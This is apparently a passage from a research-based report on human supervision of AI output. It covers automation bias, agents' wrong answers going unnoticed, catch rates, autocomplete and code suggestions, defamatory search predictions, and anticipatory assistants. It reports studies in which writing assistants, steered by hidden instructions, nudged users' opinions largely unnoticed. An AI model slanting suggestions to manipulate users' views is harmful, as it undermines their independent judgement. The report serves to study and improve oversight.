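Errors in AI advice can mislead experts too. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 physicians six written cases with advice from a language model. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half of them received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. This group's average diagnostic score was about 73%, compared with 85% for the physicians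 whose advice had no planted errors.

This trial shows that wrong advice leads to worse diagnoses than right advice. Nobody worked without advice, so part of the gap could come from help that the first group didn't get. Errors in half of the cases are also far more common than a hospital would tolerate. If rare errors are harder to catch, physicians might miss a larger share of them in practice, though they would also have more reason to check when treating a real patient.

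Software agents are harder to supervise because the user has to judge a long series of actions as well as an answer. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 10 of 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task ended with a wrong result. The agent had described every step, but participants found the descriptions long and repetitive. Several looked only at the final answer unless something in it seemed odd. One noticed that the agent was using an unofficial website but trusted it anyway.

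In a second study, 12 people judged finished tasks using three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a written answer linked each claim to a screenshot, and a checklist set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked answer and 65% with the checklist. The three designs used different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and an agent can follow a reasonable process and still make a mistake such as copying the wrong price.

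The third study tested a new interface built around the checklist. The 12 participants found errors faster (effect size 0.65), but their accuracy barely improved (0.18), and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues don't consider that gain meaningful. When participants missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right (0.85). Twelve people are too few to rule out a moderate gain in accuracy, but the rise in confidence is still worrying because a user who is sure of a wrong answer has no reason to check it again. A company that measured only how quickly and confidently people approved the agent's work would have considered the interface a clear success.

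### Why people may catch fewer errors as accuracy rises

A more accurate system can leave more errors in the finished work if its users catch a smaller share of them. Suppose a system is 95% accurate and its users catch 90% of its errors. Out of 1,000 outputs, 50 are wrong and users miss 5 of them. Now suppose an improved version is 99% accurate, but users catch 40% of its errors. Out of 1,000 outputs, 10 are wrong and users miss 6 of them.

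People could become this much worse at catching errors for several reasons. The visual search experiment shows that people miss rare things more often even when no machine is involved. They also come to trust a system that keeps being right, and they have less reason to spend time checking, as in Lijo's model.

People can check a system less over time even if it never improves. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang had 41 students steer with a joystick while an aid told them whether photographs on another screen showed a threat. The aid was right 80% of the time throughout. Between the first 25 trials and the last 25, the share of alerts that students acted on without looking at the photographs rose from 29% to 54%. When the aid gave no alert, the share of cases in which they accepted this without looking rose from 44% to 65%.

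It isn't clear that these students did anything wrong. Their scores for finding threats hardly changed, while their steering scores rose by almost a third because they spent more time steering. Complacency means checking less than the error rate warrants, so a drop in checking doesn't prove complacency by itself. Checking less would be much harder to defend if a missed threat did serious harm.

Individual students also differed widely from the averages. By the end, about 16 of the 41 students followed more than 90% of the alerts without looking, and almost as many did so for fewer than 10%. A company that tested only a handful of staff could easily measure a catch rate far above or below that of the rest of its staff.

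Users of a reliable system may also take longer to notice that it has become worse. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, analysed an experiment in which 60 people used an aid to look for scratches on phone screens. In some sessions the aid became less reliable without warning. Over 100 trials, an aid that started at 90% reliability had to lose 4.6 percentage points, a 46% increase in errors, before half of the participants would report a decline. An aid that started at 75% had to lose only 2.5 points, a 10% increase in errors.

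Much of that difference may come from how willing people were to report a decline. According to the curves Tan and colleagues fitted, about 31% of people using the 75% aid would report a decline within 100 trials when there was none, compared with 9% of people using the 90% aid. With a real decline of 10 points, the figures were 91% and 94%. People using the 90% aid were slower to report small declines, but they raised fewer false alarms and were no worse at spotting a large decline.

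Harvard D3, a research institute, describes an experiment with recruiters that gives the clearest evidence that a more accurate AI system can lead to worse results. The recruiters assessed job applications either without AI or with a system they knew to be about 99%, 85% or 75% accurate. Those with the 75% system did better than those with the 85% system. They also spent longer on each application and checked more of the AI's output.

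### When a better system still gives better results

In experiments with alerts and diagnostic aids, people usually do better when the aid is more reliable. Six of the studies that Rein and colleagues pooled tested aids at two levels of reliability, and people did better with the more reliable aid in all six. The table gives effect sizes compared with unaided work, averaged where a study had several measures. A negative number means people did worse with the aid than without it.

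| Task | Less reliable aid | Effect | More reliable aid | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating unmanned aircraft | 64% | −0.58 | 80% | −0.18 |
| Air traffic control | 67% | 0.07 | 75% | 0.49 |
| Driving | 71% | 1.07 | 96% | 1.69 |
| Identifying combatants | 75% | 0.75 | 88% | 1.59 |
| Visual search | 75% | 1.43 | 95% | 6.12 |
| Detecting signals on a display | 95% | 0.47 | 98% | 0.81 |

These results show that a fall in catch rates doesn't have to cancel out an improvement in accuracy, but they don't refute the recruiter experiment. The sessions were short, and most of the aids were wrong often enough to remind people to keep checking. None of the aids was nearly as reliable as a system that errs once in a thousand outputs, which people might use for weeks without seeing a mistake.

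An upgrade can increase the number of uncaught errors only if the new system makes more errors than users missed with the old one. In the invented example, the improved system would leave 10 errors per 1,000 outputs if nobody checked them, while users of the old system missed 5, so uncaught errors could increase. If users had caught only 75% of the old system's errors, they would have missed 12.5 per 1,000, and the improved system would have been better even with no checking.

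That condition is most likely to hold where supervision already works well. A modest improvement in accuracy can do a lot of harm if it makes a team that catches nearly every error relax, but a team that catches only a third of the errors would probably still benefit. The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful and hard to find. If the improved system has mostly stopped making obvious mistakes, the remaining ones may be both harder to catch and more harmful.

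A supervisor can also make a good system worse by overruling it when it is right. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe summarise earlier research in which people with highly reliable aids did better than people working alone, but worse than if they had always followed the aid. With poor aids, people sometimes kept following advice they would have done better to ignore.

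### Paying people to stay vigilant

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, made the earlier point that vigilance costs more as AI becomes more accurate. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that checking takes effort whether or not there are errors to find, so people need more pay to keep looking when errors are rare.

An invented example shows why the pay can rise even though the work stays the same. Checking a batch of documents costs a worker $1 of effort and always reveals any error. The employer can't see whether the worker checked and can't fine anyone, so it pays a bonus for each batch that turns out to have no errors.

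If 10% of batches contain an error, a worker who never checks still gets the bonus 90% of the time. Checking a batch takes $1 of effort and raises the chance of a bonus by only 10 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $10 to make checking worthwhile. If 1% of batches contain an error, the bonus has to be at least $100, even though checking takes the same effort. The employer pays this bonus for every batch.

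Supervision then pays off only if errors are very costly. At the 10% error rate, spending $10 a batch pays off if an error would cost the employer more than $100. At the 1% error rate, an error would have to cost more than $10,000. If the employer could see whether the worker had checked, it could pay $1 a batch, and checking would pay off at the 1% rate if an error would cost more than $100.

According to Knowledge at Wharton, Bastani and Cachon think an organisation in this position may reasonably delay adopting the AI, let it work unsupervised and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* reports an earlier warning from Susan Athey and colleagues that giving an AI system too much authority can reduce the effort people put in.

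The argument about incentives applies best to employees who check large numbers of outputs for somebody else's benefit. It matters less when people have other reasons to be careful. For example, a pilot shares the danger with the passengers, and someone checking their own delivery address wants the parcel to arrive.

An employer can get around the problem by planting errors, because it knows where they are. In the example, it could plant an error in 10% of batches and pay $10 for each one caught. A worker who checked everything would earn an average of $1 a batch, just enough to make up for the effort, and would also catch the real errors. This would work only if workers couldn't tell planted errors from real ones.

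When planted errors are frequent, errors are common enough to be worth looking for, so the measured catch rate is valid only while the planting continues. An employer who measures a catch rate of 90% and then stops planting errors to save money no longer knows the catch rate. Each planted error also takes time to deal with, so the method suits high-volume work better than a job with ten decisions a week.

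Bastani and Cachon also favour AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. If a translation program rarely makes mistakes except with legal terms, a reviewer can concentrate on those terms and find errors fairly often. If the same number of errors were scattered at random, the reviewer would have to read everything closely and would seldom find any.

### What helps people catch more errors

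Letting people experience a system's failures during training seems to work better than telling them that it can fail. Trattner cites an experiment by Bahner and colleagues (2008) in which people who had experienced an aid's failures checked its advice more than people who had only heard about them. The experiment had only 24 participants, and people who check more don't necessarily catch more errors. But the result is consistent with the findings that physicians followed wrong advice despite 20 hours of teaching and that people monitored a system better when its reliability kept changing.

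The effect of such training may well fade, because a supervisor who saw five failures on the first day and none in the next six months has plenty of evidence that the system is safe to ignore. Repeating the exercise during normal work would amount to planting errors. It would also help people keep their reviewing skills, which they can lose if they seldom use them.

Studies have found mixed results for confidence displays, which are meant to direct attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. Wickens and Colcombe gave 12 student pilots either a simple conflict alert or one with an extra level for uncertain cases. Overall, the extra level made no difference to how quickly they responded, but it helped when the flying task was easy and slowed them down when it was hard. In an earlier experiment by Sorkin and colleagues, a similar display helped when the other task was hard. St. John and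 Manes found that a graded alert improved accuracy in a search task, but their participants had no other task to do.

A confidence display can help people catch errors only if the system reports lower confidence when it is wrong. Users who check only the entries marked as doubtful will miss every error reported with high confidence. A planted-error test should therefore include some of these errors, since a display that makes people faster on average could make them miss nearly all of them.

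Explanations are less effective than their popularity suggests. The flowchart in the agent study explained what the agent had done, and participants often took a sensible explanation as proof of a right answer. The checklist worked better, perhaps because it showed the agent's assumptions and what the agent had failed to find. Together with the fact-checking experiment described earlier, which showed people the evidence without the AI's verdict, this suggests that people benefit more from material they can use to reach their own judgement than from an account of how the system reached its judgement.

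An experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance. This method saves no time, because people do the whole task themselves and then compare answers, so it is worthwhile only if it leads to better decisions. It may suit a diagnosis, but people are unlikely to type a full search query just to compare it with a suggested one.

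Buçinca and colleagues also tested a forced delay, in which people waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion. Their main comparison grouped the delay with other designs that made people think first, so it is weak evidence that waiting alone helps. People may spend the delay thinking about the problem or doing something else. In the form-field example, where the task is short, adding 3 seconds to each check would raise the break-even accuracy from 60% to 86%, even if the delay made users catch every error.

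Tan and colleagues suggest showing users a summary of the system's recent performance, so that users can recognise scattered errors as a decline. They didn't test this. It would be easy to try where someone already records errors, and users wouldn't have to remember how often the system was wrong last month.

A company should repeat the planted-error test after applying any remedy and whenever the system changes. The old catch rate is least likely to hold after an update that makes the system more accurate, which is also when the test is easy to skip.

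## Search suggestions and text prediction that users can ignore

Search and text suggestions can be wrong more often than most assistive systems and still be useful, because people can reject a wrong one by continuing to type. But reading suggestions takes time, and a suggestion can do harm even when people ignore it.

### How query completion works

Query completion software repeats three steps as the user types. It collects candidate queries that match the letters so far, ranks them by how likely the user is to want them, and filters out any it shouldn't show. Google draws its candidates mainly from real searches and also considers the user's own past searches. A single letter can change the whole list. When the user goes from "san f" to "san fe", for example, Google replaces its predictions about San Francisco with ones about San Fernando.

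Past searches are little help with a query that nobody has typed before, so some systems also use a language model to write new suggestions. *Unifying Ranking and Generation in Query Auto-Completion* (2026) describes one such system for a catalogue of items. Large models are too slow to run at every keystroke, so the system stores suggestions for common query openings in advance. When a user types something rarer, a smaller, faster model writes suggestions in real time.

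Generated suggestions cover more queries but introduce new errors. In the paper's tests, a conventional ranking system had 84.6% coverage (roughly, how often it had something to suggest), and 0.37% of its output was unsafe. A large model with only basic fine-tuning reached 93.8% coverage, but 1.01% of its output was unsafe. The share of suggestions with no basis in the catalogue rose from 0.28% to 3.96%.

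Developers score a completion system by whether the wanted query was in the list and how near the top it was. If five people search, and the wanted query comes first for two of them, second for one, fourth for one and is missing for one, the hit rate is four out of five, or 80%. The standard measure of position, mean reciprocal rank, scores each search as 1 divided by the position of the wanted query, then averages the scores. If the missing query scores 0, the five scores are 1, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and their average is 0.55.

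Developers usually calculate this from logs of the suggestions people clicked, according to *Semantic De-boosting in e-commerce Query Autocomplete* (2025). This method leaves out searches in which the user clicked nothing, so the same five searches score 0.69. Logs are also biased towards the system that produced them. The paper tested a shopping site's search box that moved near-duplicate queries down the list to make room for different ones. The search box's score was bound to fall, and did, because the logs contained no clicks on suggestions that nobody had yet seen. The researchers relied instead on human judges and on how often people had searched for the new queries.

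### What a wrong suggestion costs

Ignoring a wrong suggestion takes no time, but the user has to read it first. In an invented example, finding the right query in the list saves 2.4 seconds of typing and selecting it takes 0.4 seconds. Reading the list takes 0.8 seconds whether or not the query is there. If the list contains the wanted query with probability $p$, reading it saves time on average when

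$$p\,(2.4 - 0.4) > 0.8$$

which means when $p$ is above 40%. This is the minimum from the break-even formula, checking time divided by the time a right output saves, because a wrong list does no harm here beyond the time spent reading it.

The required hit rate rises quickly as fewer keystrokes remain. In a simulation of predictive text, University of Cambridge researchers put the average time per keystroke at 0.26 seconds, so 2.4 seconds is about nine keystrokes. With five keystrokes left, the list in the example would have to contain the right word 89% of the time. With four left, it couldn't save time even if it was always right. The Cambridge simulation allows only 0.45 seconds to look at a suggestion and select it, which would make suggestions worthwhile for much shorter words.

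Checking suggestions too often can also cancel out the time saved. Someone who reads the list three times before the right query appears has spent 2.4 seconds reading to save 2 seconds.

### Whether suggestions make typing faster

In most experiments, word suggestions save keystrokes but not time. Quinn and Zhai, in *A Cost–Benefit Study of Text Entry Suggestion Interaction* (2016), had people copy text on a mobile keyboard that showed suggestions always, never, or only when their probability passed a threshold. The more readily the keyboard showed suggestions, the fewer keys people pressed and the more they liked it, but the more slowly they typed on average.

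Roy, Berlioux and colleagues (2021), in *Typing Efficiency and Suggestion Accuracy Influence the Benefits and Adoption*, tested whether more accurate suggestions would solve this problem. They had 36 people each copy phrases on a desktop computer, a tablet and a phone. They defined accuracy as the share of keystrokes a user could save by always taking the right suggestion as soon as it appeared. For example, if "calm" appears after the user has typed "ca", taking it saves two letters and the space that follows. A third of the participants had suggestions that were 10% accurate, a third 50% and a third 90%.

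| Device | Words per minute without suggestions | Words per minute with suggestions (all accuracy levels) | Keystrokes saved at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | 76.5 | 68.2 | 15% |
| Tablet | 35.0 | 32.6 | 55% |
| Phone | 29.9 | 30.8 | 62% |

Participants used suggestions more when the suggestions were more accurate, but only slow typists with very accurate suggestions typed faster than they did without any. On the desktop, suggestions didn't help at any level of accuracy. People whose suggestions were 10% or 50% accurate got only about 15% of the possible savings, probably because they had learned that the list was rarely worth reading. Roy and colleagues measured the accuracy of Apple's software as 55% with one suggestion and 69% with three, well below the 90% condition.

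The experiment was artificial in some ways. Participants used an unfamiliar keyboard on their phones and tablets, and the software withheld correct suggestions to keep its accuracy at the chosen level. Some people in the 10% group felt that it was avoiding the correct word on purpose. Participants also copied text, so the experiment did not measure whether suggestions help people decide what to write.

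Later evidence from people's own phones supports the same conclusion. *How We Type with Word Suggestions* (Li and Feit, 2025), an eye-tracking study of people who used suggestions every day, found that 68% of looks at the suggestion list ended without a selection. The software caused only about half of these. In 43.6% of cases, people looked directly at the right word but still typed it by hand. They would have typed faster without the suggestions, because their habits of checking the list didn't match how often it could help.

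People may have good reasons to use suggestions that slow them down. *Typing Behavior is About More than Speed* (2023) analysed 15,162 mobile users, found that slower typists used suggestions more often and lost speed by doing so, and identified eight ways of using them. Some people use a suggestion to correct a mistake or add a capital letter. Someone unsure how to spell "accommodate" may care more about getting it right than about losing half a second. A calculation based only on time saved will therefore set the required accuracy too high for these users.

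Longer suggestions can also help people decide what to write. Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021) had 156 people compose emails with no suggested phrases or with one, three or six at a time. Offering several phrases gave people ideas but made writing less efficient, and non-native speakers benefited more from the larger choice.

A simulation suggests that accuracy can even be too high. In *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing*, Li and Feit (2026) trained software agents to type with limited attention and memory, letting them learn when to look at the list of suggestions. More accurate suggestions led the agents to use them more, but could also make them rely on the list too much and check it more often without success. The best trade-off was at 60–70% accuracy. Human supervisors can similarly become less careful as a system improves, but the typists here were simulated, with a preference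 for suggestions that the researchers built in. Roy and colleagues' human participants were fastest at 90% accuracy. The simulation's more practical finding is that favouring longer words made typing more efficient, as expected from the arithmetic above.

### Code completion

Coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot make similar suggestions. As a programmer types, they suggest the rest of the line or several more lines, which the programmer can accept or ignore. Wrong code is harder to spot than a wrong search suggestion because it can look right, so checking takes longer and an accepted error may go unnoticed until the program fails.

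People often judge these assistants by the share of suggestions that programmers accept, but programmers may accept a suggestion before they finish checking it. *Reading Between the Lines* (2022) found that when programmers accepted a suggestion and put off thinking about it, they checked it immediately afterwards 53.2% of the time. Checking took an average of 3.25 seconds when counting only the time before acceptance, and 15.21 seconds when including the time afterwards. The medians were lower, at 1.99 and 6.48 seconds, so a few suggestions must have taken much longer to check than the rest.

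This difference affects when a suggestion is worth showing. Suppose an accepted suggestion saves 20 seconds of typing and a rejected one wastes 3 seconds. If checking an accepted suggestion takes 3.25 seconds, showing it saves time when the programmer is at least 15% likely to accept it. If checking takes 15.21 seconds, the threshold rises to 39%.

*When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for making this decision. It trains a series of models on programmers' past decisions to estimate how likely a programmer is to accept a suggestion, and hides those with a low chance. This saves the programmer both waiting time and checking time. Tested on records from 535 programmers, the method could have hidden a significant fraction of the suggestions they rejected. Because the test was retrospective, it couldn't show how programmers would behave if they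 saw fewer suggestions.

Mozannar and colleagues also found that rewarding a system for acceptance can lower the quality of its suggestions. The suggestions most likely to be accepted may be short and obvious ones, such as a closing bracket, which save almost no typing. A better target would be the time saved after accounting for all checking and repairs, though that is much harder to record than a key press.

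### Harm to people who never see the suggestion

A defamatory search prediction can harm the person it names, even though searchers can ignore it. In 2013, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a complaint from a company and its founder, after Google suggested "Scientology" and the German word for "fraud" alongside the founder's name. The court held that such predictions could infringe a person's rights of personality. It didn't require Google to check every prediction in advance, but held that Google could be liable if it failed to act once it knew of a violation.

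Human control doesn't work here because the suggestion harms someone other than the person who can reject it. A customer looking up the founder's address might never click on "fraud", but has still read it and may be unable to tell whether it is true. Google says its predictions "aren't assertions of facts or opinions", but accepts that people might sometimes take them as such. Because predictions reflect real searches, people who click on an accusation out of curiosity could help keep it in the list.

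Stereotypes raise a similar problem, although they don't name anyone. *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026) uses gender-biased statements taken from Google's Spanish predictions, including one that translates as "Men suppress their feelings". A user could easily dismiss that prediction, but a measure based on clicks would miss any harm from reading it.

A list can also mislead by what it leaves out. Google says that autocomplete doesn't simply show the most common queries on a topic, and warns against comparing it with Google Trends, its tool for measuring the popularity of searches. A query may be missing because few people search for it or because Google has removed it, and the user can't tell which. Someone who types a politician's name and sees only harmless predictions might conclude that nobody is asking about a scandal, when Google has in fact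 removed those queries. Only searchers who already know about the scandal can get around the omission by typing the query in full.

### Suggestions that change what people think

Suggestions can also influence the person who reads them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote unaided. The others had a writing assistant, built on the language model GPT-3, that suggested continuations whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made it suggest arguments either that social media is good or that it is bad.

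People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue in its favour, and an assistant critical of social media had a similar effect in the opposite direction. Some people's opinions also shifted. In a survey after the task, 45% of people with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. The effect sizes in the survey were small, at 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, compared with about 0.5 for the effect on what people wrote.

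Laziness explains only part of this. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5% in full from the assistant. The assistant had the largest effect on people who finished in under 160 seconds, but it still influenced those who took four to six minutes, which was ample time to write the five required sentences.

Few participants noticed the assistant's slant, even though they could read and refuse every word it suggested. Only 10% of those whose own view matched the assistant's said its suggestions were unbalanced. Among those who disagreed with it, 30% said this, while more than half called it balanced and reasonable. If a slanted assistant counts as an error, these are very low detection rates.

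Jakesch and colleagues chose a strongly biased model and a topic on which few people have fixed views, so their results show that such an assistant can change users' views, but not whether ordinary ones do. They also surveyed participants soon after the writing task, so the study doesn't show how long the change lasts.

A larger study has since found the same effect on more divisive subjects. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people, whose attitudes again moved toward the assistant's position. A news summary, Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, puts the shift at about half a point on a five-point scale, on issues such as the death penalty and whether people convicted of serious crimes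 should vote. It adds that attitudes moved even when people didn't accept the suggested text.

According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, telling participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't prevent their attitudes from shifting. The suggestions also influenced people more than ready-made arguments did. The researchers attribute this to people writing the biased view themselves, since expressing a view can lead a person to hold it.

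That explanation is incomplete if people who rejected the suggestions also changed their minds. *Reactive Writers* (2026) proposes that a suggestion may influence which ideas a writer considers next, because it arrives while the writer is still working out what to say. A person who was going to write about keeping in touch with family might see a suggested sentence about online bullying, delete it, and then write about bullying in their own words. The paper compares this to the way news coverage affects which issues the public thinks are important. It describes its evidence as not strictly causal, but the idea fits Jakesch and colleagues' finding that the assistant influenced people from their first sentence onward rather than persuading them gradually.

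Suggestions without a political message can also influence writing. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which people wrote more positive reviews when the suggestions were positive, and in which Indian authors using AI described Indian festivals and food in more generic or exotic terms. It also notes evidence that longer suggestions may influence opinions more. A four-word search prediction may therefore have less influence than an assistant that writes two sentences at a time, and the effects in these experiments may not apply to search boxes. Science News Explores' *Sneaky*, a report on the 2026 study, distinguishes between completing simple emails, where the influence may not matter much, and writing about social issues.

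### Which predictions Google removes

Google uses automated systems to block predictions that break its policies, and staff remove those that the systems miss, along with close variations. It bars predictions that are dangerous, harassing, hateful, sexually explicit, terrorist, violent or vulgar. It also has four rules written specifically for autocomplete:

- On elections, it removes predictions that someone could read as a position for or against a politician or party, or as a claim about voting or the integrity of the process.
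- On health, it removes claims that could be medically hazardous.
- For named individuals, it removes sensitive or disparaging terms that may relate to harassment or sexualization, or that expose private information in a way that could lead to fraud or identity theft.
- It removes predictions that someone could read as accusing a person or group of a serious malevolent act, unless there is well-established or expert evidence.

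Google may make exceptions to its autocomplete rules for artistic, educational, historical, documentary or scientific material, and for predictions that help people understand current events. Its systems may also block predictions that are unlikely to lead to reliable content, such as rumours after a major news event. Google says it doesn't want people to think autocomplete is confirming these rumours. Users can report predictions they think break the rules.

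Google once removed hateful predictions only when they were about a protected group, according to an early account, Search Engine Land's *How Google Instant’s Autocomplete Suggestions Work*. Google still suggested "i hate my mom" to anyone who typed "i hate my". Search Engine Land's *Google expanding types of predictions they remove from autocomplete* reports that Google later widened its rules after public anger over particular predictions.

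### The case for and against filtering

The main argument for filtering is that removing a useful prediction does little harm. In the invented example, a searcher who isn't shown the right query loses about 2 seconds typing it in full. If showing a defamatory prediction once did as much harm as wasting an hour of someone's time, the filter could wrongly hide up to 1,800 useful predictions for every harmful one it stopped before it did more harm than good. A filter for search predictions can therefore have low precision, though one that blocked the search results themselves would need much higher precision.

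That calculation assumes the searcher knows what to type. Someone who doesn't may never find the information if the prediction is missing, and nobody will report the mistake because nobody can see it. Broad rules make such mistakes more likely. When Google introduced its election rule, Engadget explained that the search box wouldn't complete "you can vote by" with "phone". But the rule covers claims about voting methods in general, so it would presumably also remove a true completion such as "mail".

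Filtering also gives one company a lot of influence over which questions people see as normal. Google has to decide which accusations have enough evidence and which current events justify an exception. Publishing the rules helps, but users can't check how the company applies them unless they know what it has removed. Google could reduce this problem by telling users when it has withheld predictions on a topic, but a notice beside a person's name might itself suggest that there was something to hide.

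A filter that judges one suggestion at a time is also poorly suited to detecting political bias. No reasonable rule would block a sentence saying that social media helps people keep in touch, or one saying that it can make people lonely. The assistant is biased only if it offers one much more often than the other. To find this bias, a developer has to collect many suggestions on the same subject and count how many take each side. Jakesch and colleagues did this to check that their assistant was as biased as they intended, and their raters judged that 86% of its full-sentence suggestions supported the chosen side. A company could run the same test on an assistant meant to be neutral.

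## Interfaces that act before they are asked

An anticipatory interface prepares information or an action that nobody has requested, so a wrong guess can interrupt a person who wanted no help. A search box, by contrast, suggests nothing until someone starts typing.

### Guessing the goal, the moment and the content

Google's Pixel phones have a feature that offers information before the user asks for it. Google calls it Magic Cue on the Pixel 10 and Proactive Assistance on the Pixel 11. According to TecnoAndroid's *Android Auto, Magic Cue di Gemini nel codice*, the phone shows a restaurant's Google Maps card when a message mentions the restaurant. It can also bring up flight details during a conversation and warn about clashing appointments.

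In November 2026, Google announced that the feature would come to Android Auto, its system for car displays, starting with Pixel owners. GoogleWatchBlog's *Android Auto* (2026) repeats an example from the announcement in which a friend texts to ask where to meet for Pilates, and the software finds the confirmation email and offers the driver the address to tap.

The software has to guess what the driver wants, when to offer it and which address is right, and any of these guesses can be wrong. The driver may want to reply that they aren't coming, the suggestion may appear just as they are joining a motorway, or the email may be about last month's class at a different studio. If each guess is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all three are right only 73% of the time.

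These failures also differ in how easily people catch them. Drivers know whether they want to send an address and whether they are too busy to look, but a wrong address looks just like a correct one.

Other assistants take on longer tasks. Root.cz's *Prichádza éra osobných inteligentných asistentov* lists xAI's Grok Bot for work, Meta's Muse for personal tasks and Google's Gemini Spark, all of which can run around the clock. Siegler (2026) notes in *Profoundly Proactive* that Muse was still at the top of the App Store six weeks after its launch, but thinks most people have no idea what to do with such assistants. If users don't know what they want from an assistant, its guesses about their goals are likely to be poor.

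### Acting, asking or waiting

Horvitz's comparison between acting and waiting also allows for asking the user. Let $q$ be the time it takes to read and answer the question. As before, $p$ is the probability that the user wants the help, $B$ is what a wanted action gains and $C$ is what an unwanted one loses. If the user always answers correctly, asking gains $pB - q$ on average. This is better than waiting when $pB$ is greater than $q$, and better than acting when $(1-p)C$ is greater than $q$. The software should therefore ask when

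$$\frac{q}{B} < p < 1 - \frac{q}{C}$$

It should wait when $p$ is below this range and act when $p$ is above it.

In the invented appointment example from earlier, a wanted form saves 10 seconds and an unwanted one wastes 20 if the user is concentrating on something else. If a question takes 3 seconds, the software should wait when the probability that the user wants the form is below 30%, ask when it is between 30% and 85%, and act when it is above 85%. If a question takes 7 seconds, asking is never the best choice, and the software should act above $p^*$, which is 67%.

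This version assumes that a question is equally burdensome whether or not the user wants help. Horvitz gives the two cases separate utilities but still gets two thresholds. His email program, LookOut, lets users change the utilities or set both thresholds directly.

The same product can switch between all three options. In the university lecture *AI as Design Material*, Mutlu gives the example of Google Maps, which automatically reroutes a driver around a closed road, asks whether they want a route that is five minutes faster, and otherwise just shows the traffic.

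Mutlu also discusses the Apple Watch, which asks a wearer who seems to have fallen whether they are OK and calls the emergency services after 60 seconds. He describes the threshold for this call as high. But if a false call only embarrasses the wearer, as he suggests, Horvitz's comparison gives a very low threshold. For example, if calling after a real fall does 500 times as much good as a false call does harm, the watch should call whenever a real fall is more than 0.2% likely. A better reason for caution is that false calls waste dispatchers' and ambulance crews' time. Asking the wearer first prevents many of these calls.

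### How LookOut decides

LookOut uses a text classifier to estimate how likely it is that the user wants to schedule something, then compares this estimate with the two thresholds. Horvitz trained the classifier on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to the calendar.

If the probability is high enough, or the user says yes to a question, LookOut works out the date and time. It counts from the date the sender wrote the message, so "tomorrow" in an email written yesterday means today. It then opens the calendar and fills in the draft appointment.

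When LookOut can't identify the day of an appointment, it shows the relevant week instead of guessing. The user still has to choose a day, but doesn't have to find the right week or delete an appointment from the wrong day. Horvitz recommends this kind of partial help more generally, because doing less but getting it right can save the user from undoing a mistake.

The timing of LookOut's offers also matters. Horvitz recorded how long people spent on an email before opening the calendar, and found that they spent longer on longer messages, up to a point. LookOut waits about that long before offering help, and can learn an individual user's pace.

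If LookOut asks a question and gets no reply, it apologizes and disappears. It waits longer if the user probably wants help, or if its microphone picks up a "hmmm". Treating silence as a no makes sense here, because a user who misses the question can still open the calendar by hand. The watch calls for help when it gets no reply, which also makes sense, because an unconscious person can't call an ambulance.

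LookOut keeps learning by recording which emails lead the user to open the calendar within a set time. Some of these records will be wrong. For example, if someone reads an invitation but waits until after lunch to schedule the meeting, LookOut may record the email as unrelated to scheduling.

Horvitz's paper explains the design but doesn't measure how much time LookOut saved or how often it was right. According to Mutlu, LookOut never became a product, though similar features now appear in Gmail and Google Calendar.

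### Choosing which errors to make

Lowering the threshold for offering help produces fewer misses and more false alarms. Kocielnik and colleagues used the two versions of their email assistant described earlier to test how people react to this trade-off. Participants handled 20 emails and could click a highlighted meeting request for a shortcut to the calendar.

| | Version that avoided misses | Version that avoided false alarms |
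|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 8 | 2 |
| Misses | 2 | 8 |
| Accuracy as users perceived it | 71% | 58% |
| Acceptance, on a 7-point scale | 5.65 | 5.12 |

People thought the version that avoided misses was much more accurate, although both were right half the time. The researchers attributed this to users recovering more easily from false alarms. For example, if ignoring a wrong highlight takes 2 seconds and a missed request takes an extra 20 seconds to schedule by hand (both figures are invented), errors waste 56 seconds with the version that avoids misses and 164 seconds with the other.

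The result reverses when the program sends invitations without asking. If each false alarm then takes two minutes to cancel and explain, the version that avoids misses would waste 1,000 seconds, and the one that avoids false alarms would waste 400. A designer should therefore allow more of whichever error is easier to undo and reconsider the balance whenever the program starts to do more on its own.

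The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of error type. Both versions correctly flagged five meeting requests, but one missed two more and the version that avoided false alarms missed eight. People using the latter therefore had 13 meetings to arrange instead of 7, and had to arrange eight of them by hand. That extra work could have lowered their ratings even if they didn't mind misses more than false alarms.

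Requests are also much rarer in most inboxes than in this test, so avoiding every miss would add more false alarms for each extra request caught. In the earlier invented table of 10,000 emails, the program missed 10 requests. Suppose a lower threshold caught all 10 but added 300 false alarms. With the same times as above, users would save 200 seconds on the caught requests but lose 600 to the false alarms.

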